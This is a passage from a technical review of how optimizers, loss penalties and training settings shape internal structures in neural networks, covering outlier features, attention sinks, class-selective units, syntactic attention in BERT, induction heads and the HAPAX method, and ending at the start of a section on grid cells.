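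Shampoo and SOAP scale coordinates separately, but only after rotating to axes that they compute from the gradients. SOAP runs AdamW in those axes. If the weights' axes rotate, the computed axes rotate with them. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler variant, OrthoAdam. It chooses a random rotation for each set of parameters before training, runs Adam on the rotated gradient and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam still favours certain axes, but they are random and differ between layers, much like the separate rotations in Elhage and colleagues' second model.

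### Kurtosis and its dependence on the axes

Comparing optimizers requires a measure of outliers. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first compute $s_j$, the root mean square of channel $j$ over all tokens, and then define kurtosis as

$$\mathrm{Kurt}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of channels. Kurtosis is 1 if all channels are equally large and $d$ if one channel contains everything. For a single token with the vector (10, 0, 0, 0), the numerator is 2,500 and the denominator is 25², or 625, so kurtosis is 4. One rotation turns this vector into (5, 5, 5, 5), whose kurtosis is 1. Both vectors have length 10, and anyone who knows the rotation can recover one from the other, so they contain the same information. Kurtosis measures how well a representation lines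 up with the axes as well as how uneven it is.

The papers also compute kurtosis differently, so the numbers below are comparable only within a paper. Elhage et al. and Kaul et al. compute it across each token's channels after subtracting their mean, which gives 3 for a normal distribution. Some papers subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution.

### Changing the optimizer and little else

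He and colleagues trained OPT-125M with AdamW and with SOAP, using the same learning rate and $\epsilon$. They compared three architectures: the standard pre-norm design, Bondarenko and colleagues' gated attention, and their own Outlier Protected block.

| Architecture | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity | After 8-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
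| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | AdamW | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

In the standard architecture, SOAP reduced kurtosis twelvefold and improved perplexity, so worse training can't explain the lower kurtosis. The gated model shows that results can also depend on other training settings. Its kurtosis was only 4.5 with Bondarenko and colleagues' original settings, but it rose to 28.8 when He and colleagues removed dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training.

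Adam's settings also affect outlier features. A larger $\epsilon$ weakens the per-parameter scaling where gradients are small. Raising it from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ in the standard model lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6 and perplexity from 15.40 to 15.19. In other runs, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers without slowing training. He et al. also split the growth of kurtosis into terms with different powers of the learning rate and found that the higher powers account for most of it. This may be why large per-parameter step sizes produce outliers so effectively.

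The Outlier Protected block shows that Adam alone isn't enough to produce outlier features. The block has no normalization layers before its attention and feed-forward sublayers. Instead, it shrinks each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and it usually normalizes queries and keys so that attention doesn't collapse onto single tokens. With AdamW, it matched the standard architecture's perplexity at 320 million parameters (16.2) and at 1.2 billion (13.9). In a longer 1.2-billion-parameter run on about 90 billion tokens, its loss stayed close to the standard model's and its kurtosis was at least ten times lower. At 7 billion parameters and 6 billion tokens, the standard model's kurtosis, averaged over layers, exceeded 600, while the Outlier Protected model's peaked below 10 at the same loss.

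In the 7-billion-parameter runs, raising $\epsilon$ to 10⁻⁵ also removed the standard model's outliers, bringing its kurtosis below 10. But training became much slower, so this result fails the condition of matched performance. All of He and colleagues' largest runs used AdamW, so their evidence that changing the optimizer removes outliers comes from models of about 130 million parameters.

### Separating the effects of attention and the optimizer

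Kaul and colleagues varied both the optimizer and the softmax. Their "softmax-1" adds 1 to the denominator, which is equivalent to the learnable sink in GPT-OSS with $b$ fixed at zero. The table shows their results for a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. The attention column shows how often, as a share of all heads and tokens, the first token received the most attention.

| Softmax | Optimizer | Perplexity | First token attended to most | Kurtosis at first token | Kurtosis at other tokens |
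|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 22.9 | 52.7% | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 22.7 | 2.4% | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 42.4% | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 1.9% | 10.1 | 7.3 |

OrthoAdam alone reduced kurtosis sevenfold at tokens after the first but left it high at the first token, where massive activations occur. Softmax-1 alone did not reduce kurtosis at the later tokens. In this model, outlier features therefore depend mainly on the optimizer, while removing the extreme values at the first token requires replacing both Adam and ordinary softmax. The two effects are harder to separate in a Llama-style model of the same size, where OrthoAdam alone hardly changed kurtosis at the later tokens (170.0 and 169.5), but adding softmax-1 lowered it to 6.9.

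Shorter runs with softmax-1 help to identify which part of Adam causes outlier features. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70.5 with RMSProp (which keeps $v$ but not $m$), 5.0 with SGD and momentum (which keeps $m$ but not $v$) and 3.0 with OrthoAdam. The SGD model reached a lower perplexity than the Adam model, 25.3 against 26.6, but only after training eight times as long. The SGD result suggests that $v$ alone is responsible, although Kaul and colleagues blame both running averages. There is also a mathematical reason to rule out $m$, which is an average of past gradients and so rotates with the axes and can't favour any of them.

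These runs used a normalization with a single scale. When Kaul and colleagues restored the usual separate scale for each channel, kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose from 3.0 to 380.9. The standard model used by He and colleagues also had separate scales, yet SOAP kept its kurtosis low. The two teams used different optimizers and measured kurtosis differently, so it isn't clear whether their results conflict.

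### Muon at larger scale

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested Muon in a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters. They combined it with two changes to the architecture: a normalization with a single scale, and learned matrices after the embedding layer (which turns tokens into vectors) and before the output layer. These matrices can spread an outlier over many channels, and engineers can merge them into the neighbouring layers after training. The table gives the excess kurtosis for runs on 100 billion tokens.

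| Optimizer | Single scale | Embedding matrices | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | no | no | 1818.56 | 11.4 | 80,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | no | no | 1575.12 | 11.4 | 10,000 |
| Muon for all layers | no | no | 361.35 | 11.7 | 800,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | yes | no | 66.69 | 11.2 | 44.2 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | no | yes | 703.23 | 12.3 | 114.6 |
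| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | yes | yes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

Only the full combination eliminated the outliers, and it did not raise perplexity. Its average score on ten benchmarks was 41.4, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model. Park and colleagues then trained a model with the full combination on a trillion tokens, and kurtosis stayed low throughout.

Muon alone, with Adam still training the embeddings, reduced kurtosis by only 13 percent. Applying Muon to the embeddings as well reduced it much further, which suggests that Adam can introduce outliers through the embeddings even when another optimizer trains everything else. But the table has no Adam model with both architectural changes, so it can't show that Muon is necessary. Elhage and colleagues' experiment provides part of the missing comparison. Their model with a single scale still formed outliers under Adam, but it had no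 embedding matrices.

The partial result matters because Muon has since become common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu AI used it to pretrain GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and that DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4. It adds that embeddings, output layers and scalar parameters still use AdamW. Park and colleagues' runs suggest that a model trained with Muon may still have outliers.

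### Changed computation or changed basis

When an optimizer lowers kurtosis, the network may represent text differently, or it may have the same representation in rotated axes. He and colleagues derive an identity that helps to tell these apart. Let $X$ be the matrix of activations for $n$ tokens and $d$ channels, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\ne j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

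The right side depends only on the lengths of the tokens' vectors and the angles between them, so no rotation can change it. The second term on the left measures how strongly different channels vary together. A rotation can lower kurtosis only by raising this term. In the four-channel example, (10, 0, 0, 0) becomes (2, 0, 0, 0) after scaling, and the left side is 16 + 0. The rotated vector becomes (1, 1, 1, 1) after scaling, which gives 4 + 12.

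A change in the representation can alter the total. If two tokens both have the vector (2, 0, 0, 0), kurtosis is 4 and the total is 64. If one of them changes to (0, 2, 0, 0), kurtosis falls to 2 and the total falls to 32. This change also makes the two tokens distinguishable, which a rotation could not do.

He and colleagues found that outliers and similarity between tokens occur together under AdamW. In the standard model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer whose kurtosis exceeded 1,000 also had the most similar tokens, with an average correlation above 0.8. They add that this link depends on whether the optimizer scales coordinates separately. That would make sense if tokens can remain similar under SOAP while their shared component is spread over many channels. Reporting the right side of the identity alongside kurtosis for every optimizer would show how much of each reduction in kurtosis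 comes from rotation.

Some of the practical benefit of removing outliers clearly comes from how activations align with the coordinate axes. Park and colleagues quantized their two models, each trained on a trillion tokens, to 4 bits. With simple rounding, perplexity was 14,476 for the Adam model and 45.9 for the model without outliers. QuaRot, which rotates a finished model before rounding, lowered these to 16.6 and 14.4. SpinQuant, which learns the rotations, lowered them to 14.9 and 13.7. The Adam model had therefore lost very little information that mattered for prediction, and its high perplexity under simple rounding came from activations that were badly aligned with the axes.

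But Muon and Adam produce networks that differ by more than a rotation. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compared GPT-2 Medium models trained with each. With Muon, the activations were spread over more directions, with a smaller share of their energy in the strongest ones. Rotating the activations would not change either measure. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found that fine-tuning an Adam-pretrained model with Muon gives worse perplexity than continuing with Adam. Muon takes equivalent steps in any axes, so if the pretrained model were only a rotated version of one Muon could have produced, fine-tuning it with Muon should work well. Adam still trains some of the parameters when Muon is used, which complicates this argument, but the result still suggests a real difference in what the networks learned.

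Neither study shows whether the outliers disappeared through a change of computation, but a partial answer is possible for the first token in Kaul and colleagues' largest model. That token's largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 56,798 to 182 with softmax-1 and OrthoAdam. Spreading a value of 56,798 across channels without shortening the vector, so that no channel exceeds 182, would take more than 97,000 channels. A model with 1.4 billion parameters has far fewer, so the vector must have become much shorter. Part of this could be a change in the overall scale of the residual stream, since the largest activation at other tokens also fell, from 7,051 to 132.

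Park and colleagues' claim that their model has attention sinks without massive activations is harder to assess. They found no activations more than six standard deviations from the mean, though many heads still attended heavily to the first token. The queries and keys in those heads had large values spread over many channels instead of concentrated in a few. A very long vector could pass the six-standard-deviation test if its length were spread evenly over the channels. It could still perform the rescaling that Qiu and colleagues attribute to outliers, because RMSNorm divides by a vector's length regardless of how that length is spread over the channels. Comparing the length of the first token's vector with the lengths of the other tokens' vectors would show whether the massive activation is gone.

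### Poorly tuned variants

A structure can also disappear because the new settings train the network badly. Sun and colleagues varied AdamW's settings and the length of training in their 7-billion-parameter model. The standard settings include a learning rate of 0.0003 and a $\beta_2$ of 0.95. ($\beta_2$ controls how slowly the average $v$ forgets old gradients.)

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
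|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3818 |
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1447 |
| Learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2251 |
| Learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3773 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2723 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1855 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12275 |
| No learning-rate decay | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2870 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1848 |

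At the lowest learning rate, well over half of the sinks disappeared, but the model also predicted text much worse, so it may not have learned enough to form them. Sun and colleagues suggest using the sink ratio as a proxy for how well optimization went. The proxy mostly works, but the model trained without learning-rate decay had more sinks and a worse perplexity than the standard one.

Doubling the training data halved the size of the largest massive activation and improved perplexity, so a twofold difference in size between two recipes could come from training length alone. Training length also affects how much a model depends on its outliers. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) followed one BERT model through pretraining and repeatedly removed its outlier channels. Accuracy after removal fell for roughly the first million steps and then slowly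 recovered.

Tuning is a particular problem when comparing optimizers, because good settings for one may be poor for another. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two vision transformers. With tuned settings and equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. With a single randomly chosen configuration, however, its expected shortfall from the best available result was 13.66 percent, compared with 7.52 percent for AdamW. An experimenter who switches to Muon without tuning it is therefore more likely to get a badly trained network. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), changing only how the learning rate decays raised the loss of a Muon model with 130 million parameters from 3.464 to 3.516. That 0.052 increase is several times the one that Qiu and colleagues attributed to clipping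 outliers at 1,000.

The main optimizer results hold up reasonably well against this objection, because SOAP, OrthoAdam with softmax-1 and the full Muon recipe all matched or improved on Adam's perplexity. For their largest runs, He and colleagues also chose settings to suit the standard architecture. Any mismatch would therefore have disadvantaged the Outlier Protected block, which still reached the same loss.

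## Training with a penalty on the structure itself

Gates, normalization layers and optimizers affect a structure only indirectly. Researchers can also work against it directly, by adding a term to the loss that grows with the structure:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda S$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, $S$ measures the structure, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A negative $\lambda$ rewards the structure. As with a change of optimizer, the architecture stays the same, and the experimenter can vary $\lambda$. But training lowers $S$ in whatever way is easiest, which may produce another form of the same structure that $S$ doesn't measure. A strong penalty can also interfere with learning the task, so the network may perform worse because of the penalty and not because it lacks the structure.

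### Class-selective units in image classifiers

Many units in an image classifier respond more strongly to one class of images than to the others. Researchers often point to such units to explain how a network recognises things, although studies that ablated them disagree about how much they matter. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked whether a network needs to learn them at all. They used convolutional networks, in which a unit is one channel of a layer, and averaged its response over all positions in the image. If $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean response to the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean response to all other classes, its class selectivity index is

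$$SI=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. A unit that responds twice as strongly to its top class as to the rest scores 1/3.

Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, and used the result as $S$. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective to classify. At each penalty strength, they trained 20 networks with different seeds.

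In ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on the small photographs of Tiny ImageNet, every penalty strength tested from 0.1 to 2.5 improved test accuracy. The best strength was 1.0, which raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 percent and lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22. At 3.0, selectivity was down to 0.12 and accuracy was back at its original level. Above 3.5, accuracy fell further and further below that level. In ResNet20, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the penalty did not improve accuracy. Reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 left accuracy unchanged, and reducing it by a factor of about 20, nearly to zero, lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. In VGG16, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about 1 percent.

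These networks therefore don't need their usual amount of selectivity. The damage from strong penalties is harder to interpret, because training may have sacrificed accuracy to lower the penalty.

The improvement in ResNet18 is also ambiguous, because many constraints on training reduce overfitting. However, rewarding selectivity also constrains training, and it lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25 percent at a strength of 5. So the effect on accuracy depends on whether the extra loss term rewards or penalizes selectivity, not only on its presence.

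### Selectivity spread over several units

A network can have a low index and still carry class-selective signals. Suppose two units have a mean response of 10 to every class except dogs, for which the first unit's mean is 11 and the second's is 9. Both have an index below 0.05. But the first response minus the second is 2 for dogs and 0 for everything else, which is perfectly selective, and the next layer can easily compute this difference. Kurtosis, when used to measure outliers, has the same weakness.

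Leavitt and Morcos looked for such hidden selectivity in two ways. First, they compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations, changes of scale and constant shifts. If the penalty had only rotated the usual representation, penalized networks would differ from ordinary ones no more than from each other. They differed more from ordinary ones at every penalty strength except the weakest one in ResNet18. So at those strengths the penalty did more than rotate the representation, but this comparison doesn't measure how much of the selectivity disappeared.

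The other test addressed that question by searching for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. These sums were always more selective than the individual units, but they became less selective as the penalty increased. So most of the network had lost some selectivity in every set of axes.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the penalty hardly changed the highest selectivity that a weighted sum of units could reach. This makes sense because the output layer computes class scores as weighted sums of the final features, so some of those sums must distinguish the classes. Near the output, the task evidently requires selective combinations of units but not selective individual units.

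### Class selectivity in the first epoch

It is puzzling that image classifiers learn so much selectivity if they can do without it. To find out why, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, through 90 epochs (complete passes through the training images) of ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It stayed high in the last of the network's four main stages but fell again within a few epochs in the other three.

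Ablating the selective units in those three stages harmed the network more in early epochs than in later ones, although the effect was unclear in one stage. Ablating random units did more damage than ablating selective units at every point in training, so the selective units were not the most important even early on.

Ranadive and colleagues then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the three stages, starting at different times. At a strength of 20, the penalty substantially lowered accuracy for the rest of training if it started at the beginning, but had little effect if it started after one epoch or later. They conclude that selective units are necessary early in training and remain in the finished network after they are no longer needed.

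This is better evidence for a structure that serves only learning than anything known about massive activations. But the penalty was very strong. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.9, and at a strength of 20, an average selectivity of 0.3 would add another 6. A network with random parameters may be unable to learn much under a penalty this strong, whatever property it targets. Starting the penalty later did no harm, but this shows only that a network can tolerate it after learning something. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property from the start of training would help to show whether early learning requires selectivity or whether the penalty was simply too strong.

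Weaker penalties caused less harm. At a strength of 1, it made little difference when the penalty started, and at 5, starting early was somewhat worse. In some runs, Ranadive and colleagues switched the penalty off after the first few epochs, and the network recovered slowly, over more than 20 epochs. Early selectivity seems to speed up learning, but a network without it can still learn the task. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs brought no further improvement.

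### Syntactic attention in BERT

In BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammar. In the sentence "The old dog chased a cat", one head may link the adjective "old" to its noun, "dog", while another links the verb "chased" to its object, "cat". *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tested whether BERT needs this syntactic attention to learn grammar.

For each type of grammatical relation, they chose the attention head that identified it best. They took that head's prediction for a word to be the other word with the largest attention weight to or from it. They measured syntactic attention as the share of correct predictions over 1,000 annotated newspaper documents. In ordinary training, this share jumped around when the loss began to fall steeply, roughly 20,000 to 30,000 steps in. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences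 from ungrammatical ones.

This order of events suggests a causal link but can't establish one. Nor did differences between seeds support a link. Among 25 published BERT models that differed only in their seeds, those with more accurate syntactic attention had neither a lower loss nor better grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the loss. If $\alpha_{ij}^{(h)}$ is the attention weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$, the penalty for a grammatically linked pair is

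$$\gamma(x_i,x_j)=\max_h \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}+\max_h \alpha_{ji}^{(h)}$$

where each maximum covers all heads in all layers. They added $\lambda$ times the sum of this quantity over all linked pairs, using a positive $\lambda$ to suppress syntactic attention and a negative one to promote it. An automatic parser supplied the links for the training text.

The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. GLUE is the set of language-understanding tasks on which Liao and Monz tested BERT models without outliers. The grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is unacceptable, for example because it uses "himself" instead of "themselves" to refer to "these patients". A pair counts as correct if the model assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence, so guessing scores 0.50.

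| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training lowered the grammar score and raised the loss. Promoting it raised the loss far more but left the grammar score unchanged, so the lower grammar score seems to come specifically from suppression rather than from the penalty making training worse in general.

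It is less clear what the suppression removed. The measure concerns specialised heads, but the penalty applies whenever any head gives a large weight to a grammatically linked word. It therefore makes it harder for information to move between words that affect each other's form. The experiment can't rule out that a transformer able to move this information freely would learn grammar just as well without a dedicated head for each relation.

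Many grammatically linked words are neighbours, so the penalty discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues found that in the suppressed model, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. A penalty on unrelated words at the same distances would help isolate the role of grammar. Chen and colleagues accept that the true cause may be a structure closely associated with syntactic attention.

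Chen and colleagues' claim that this attention is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong. The suppressed model scored 0.67, which is 0.17 above guessing, while the ordinary model scored 0.24 above guessing. The suppressed model therefore had about 70 percent of the usual ability by this measure. They themselves write that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it has lost.

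### Suppression for part of training

Chen and colleagues also suppressed syntactic attention temporarily, using a penalty strength of 0.001, and then returned to the ordinary loss. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the attention pattern formed earlier and more strongly than usual, and the loss at 100,000 steps was 0.02 lower. They suggest that the model had first learned useful associations that syntactic attention would otherwise have crowded out. But the advantage was no longer significant after longer training, so delaying the structure doesn't seem to improve the model permanently.

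When suppression lasted longer, however, the model started to improve by another route at about 6,000 steps, apparently by relying more on distant words. Ending suppression during this change produced the worst models on every measure. Models whose suppression ended after the change never showed the usual jump in syntactic attention, but they suffered only limited damage.

These later-released models finished training with the ordinary loss and architecture, so a lingering penalty can't explain why the jump never happened. Whether a structure forms evidently can depend on what the network learned first. The damage to the models' performance was limited, which is also evidence against the idea that BERT needs strong syntactic attention to perform well. However, Chen and colleagues don't report a model of this kind that fully matched an ordinarily trained one.

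### Induction heads and in-context learning

Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token. Suppose a text contains "Marta Kovacs" and later "Marta" again, and each name is a single token. A previous-token head in an earlier layer marks "Kovacs" as preceded by "Marta". At the second "Marta", the induction head uses that mark to attend to "Kovacs" and raises the probability that "Kovacs" comes next.

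Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, observed that induction heads form abruptly, at the same time as the loss drops and in-context learning suddenly improves. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to do better on later text. The researchers measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and proposed that induction heads are the source of much of it.

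To test the link, they changed the architecture so that induction heads would form more easily. Each head's key for token $j$ became a mixture of two keys:

$$k_j'=\sigma k_j+(1-\sigma)k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. A head can then match a token by its predecessor without help from an earlier layer. Models with a single layer, which ordinarily can't form induction heads, now improved at in-context learning, and deeper models improved earlier than before. This is good evidence that the ability to match predecessors causes the abrupt improvement. But making a structure easier to form can't show whether in-context learning is possible without it.

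Other parts of the network may matter only while induction heads are forming. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tracked a two-layer transformer as it trained on a task that induction heads can solve. Early in training, the first-layer heads reduced the loss through their direct effect on the output. By the end, this effect, like early class selectivity, was almost irrelevant, and removing it lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 percent.

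### Copying that the penalty missed

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, set out to suppress induction heads during training. They first added the heads' average prefix-matching score to the loss. In a random sequence that appears twice, this score measures how much attention each token in the second copy gives to the token that followed its first occurrence.

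When the penalty was computed on random sequences, the model learned to avoid the pattern there but continued to copy in natural text. When it was computed on the training text, the score fell in both settings, but the model could still continue a repeated random sequence. Its heads now attended one token away from the expected position and obtained the same information there, so the function of the induction heads survived in a form the score doesn't measure.

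Şahin and colleagues also tried resetting a head to random parameters whenever its score exceeded 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced about three times as many induction heads as ordinary training. When they reset the optimizer's running averages for those heads as well, training stalled and the scores of all heads rose. Training evidently keeps producing copying as long as copying lowers the loss, so they changed the loss.

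### Leaving repeated pairs out of the loss

Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from "hapax legomenon", a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the loss if the pair formed by that token and the one before it has already appeared. In "the red fox saw the red hen", the second "red" is left out because "the red" has already appeared, but the second "the" still counts because "saw the" is new. The model still receives every token as input, but improving its prediction of the second "red" no longer lowers its loss.

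Şahin and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX left out 31.7 percent. A control run left out the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7 percent accuracy, the control with 93.5 percent and the HAPAX model with 13.3 percent. The difference therefore comes from which tokens were left out rather than how many. At the end of training, after nearly 20,000 steps, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's, so it seems to have developed some copying later.

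In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model, one head did, and its score rose gradually. Some of the remaining prefix matching may not come from any reward for copying. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as assembling words from their pieces. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained layer with such heads into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score among its later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The random initial parameters are evidently biased slightly towards prefix matching.

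To see which in-context abilities survived, they gave the models five examples of a task followed by a new case. Some tasks can be solved by copying from the prompt, while others require the model to supply the answer itself. The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Ordinary | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Give the past tense of a verb | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Name a country's capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
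| Translate a French word | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Capitalize a whole word | 78.2 | 59.0 |
| Choose the first word in a list of five | 95.6 | 17.1 |
| Find a person's name in a sentence | 72.0 | 19.9 |
| Find the colour in a list of five words | 48.4 | 49.2 |

The HAPAX model lost much of its ability to extract answers from the prompt, though not on every such task. On 34 tasks that don't require copying, its average accuracy was 19.5 percent, compared with 20.6 for the ordinary model. More examples improved its accuracy on most tasks, so it was using the prompt as well as its stored knowledge. Results were similar for models with 2.8 billion parameters, which averaged 25.2 percent with HAPAX and 23.0 with ordinary training.

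The HAPAX model learned to work from examples at about the same time as the ordinary model, but without the abrupt improvement in loss that usually accompanies this learning. It would appear to have no in-context learning by Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. That measure mostly reflects copying, because so many tokens in ordinary text complete a pair that has occurred before.

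The surviving abilities seem to depend on "function vector" heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. Şahin and colleagues found such heads in the HAPAX model, and ablating them reduced its accuracy. The main comparison used one seed, but two more pairs of runs with other seeds and different hardware showed the same general pattern.

### How the masked loss changes the task

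HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also penalizes it. It leaves the next token out of the loss if that token has followed the current one earlier in the text. An induction head's prediction is therefore wrong at every position that counts towards the loss. In the earlier example, "hen" counts, and an induction head would predict "fox" there. The model can thus lower its loss by making repeats less likely.

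The trained model shows signs of this. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. The trained model also got worse at continuing repeated natural text during training. It scored 17.4 percent at classifying texts as positive or negative, while the ordinary model scored 64.6 percent and giving the same answer every time would score about 50 percent. Both labels had usually appeared among the examples, so the trained model tended to avoid them.

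The ordinary model can succeed on some tasks by repeating an answer from the examples, so Şahin and colleagues also tested the models on prompts in which no example had the correct answer. HAPAX averaged 22.1 percent on these prompts and the ordinary model 15.1 percent. But a model that avoids repeating earlier answers has an advantage when all of them are wrong. On the positive-or-negative task, HAPAX scored 36.8 percent on the altered prompts and the ordinary model 2.7 percent. Neither average is a neutral comparison, because the original prompts favour the ordinary model and the altered prompts favour HAPAX.

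Translation and word-form tasks are more informative, because their answers rarely recur and the two kinds of prompt give almost the same scores. On translation, HAPAX averaged 6.1 percent and the ordinary model 4.3 percent. On the group of tasks that includes tenses and plurals, HAPAX averaged 39.8 percent and the ordinary model 30.3 percent. These figures show that a model can still learn from examples when its induction heads are few and weak. But HAPAX may still avoid some mistakes on these tasks by not repeating earlier answers, so its higher scores don't establish that it improves such learning.

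After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model's loss on all tokens was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the control, so its perplexity was about three times the ordinary model's. Most of this difference comes from repeated text, since the HAPAX model's loss was slightly lower than the ordinary model's on tokens that copying can't predict. The experiment therefore does not show that a language model can predict ordinary text without induction heads, because the HAPAX model performs as well as the ordinary model only if the task excludes repetition.

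Some copying also remained, so weak induction heads might still have helped the model learn from examples. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also left out repeats of similar tokens, reduced copying of random sequences by 89 percent. This model named capitals about as well as the ordinary one (29.1 and 29.6 percent), but its average over the 34 tasks fell to 10.9 percent. It had also lost more than half of its training signal, and Şahin and colleagues report no control model trained with as many tokens left out at random. The low average could therefore come from weaker copying, less training or a stronger tendency to avoid repeats.

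In 2026, George Wang and Daniel Murfet reported a more flexible way to change the loss, in work that Şahin and colleagues describe as concurrent. By changing how much selected tokens counted toward the loss in a language model with three million parameters, they could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads. Giving repeats a small weight would reduce the pressure against copying but not remove it. If a repeat is correct half the time but counts one tenth as much as other tokens, the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of only 9 percent. A more neutral version of HAPAX would, at the positions that count toward the loss, exclude from the softmax any tokens that have already followed the current one, so that the loss would neither reward nor penalize copying.

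## Grid cells in networks trained to track position

HAPAX changed which predictions a language model's loss rewarded, and this changed which attention heads the model formed. Researchers who model navigation make a similar choice, though one that is easier to overlook, when they decide the form in which a network must report its position. This choice is central to a dispute about grid cells, a type of neuron in the brain's navigation system. The dispute began when one team trained more than 11,000 networks and found grid cells in few of them.

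### Grid cells and path integration

A grid cell fires whenever an animal is at one of many places that form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the ground. Researchers call the pattern triangular or hexagonal, since each place has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells sit in the medial entorhinal cortex, which exchanges signals with the hippocampus. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires at one or several places without a regular pattern. Grid cells are grouped into modules, within which the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. The spacing changes by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next.

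Path integration means tracking one's position from one's own movement. An animal that walks 3 metres east and 4 metres north from its nest can work out that the nest is 5 metres away without seeing it. Small errors add up, so the method works best on short journeys. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (2025) cites lesion studies in which damage to the medial entorhinal cortex impaired path integration.

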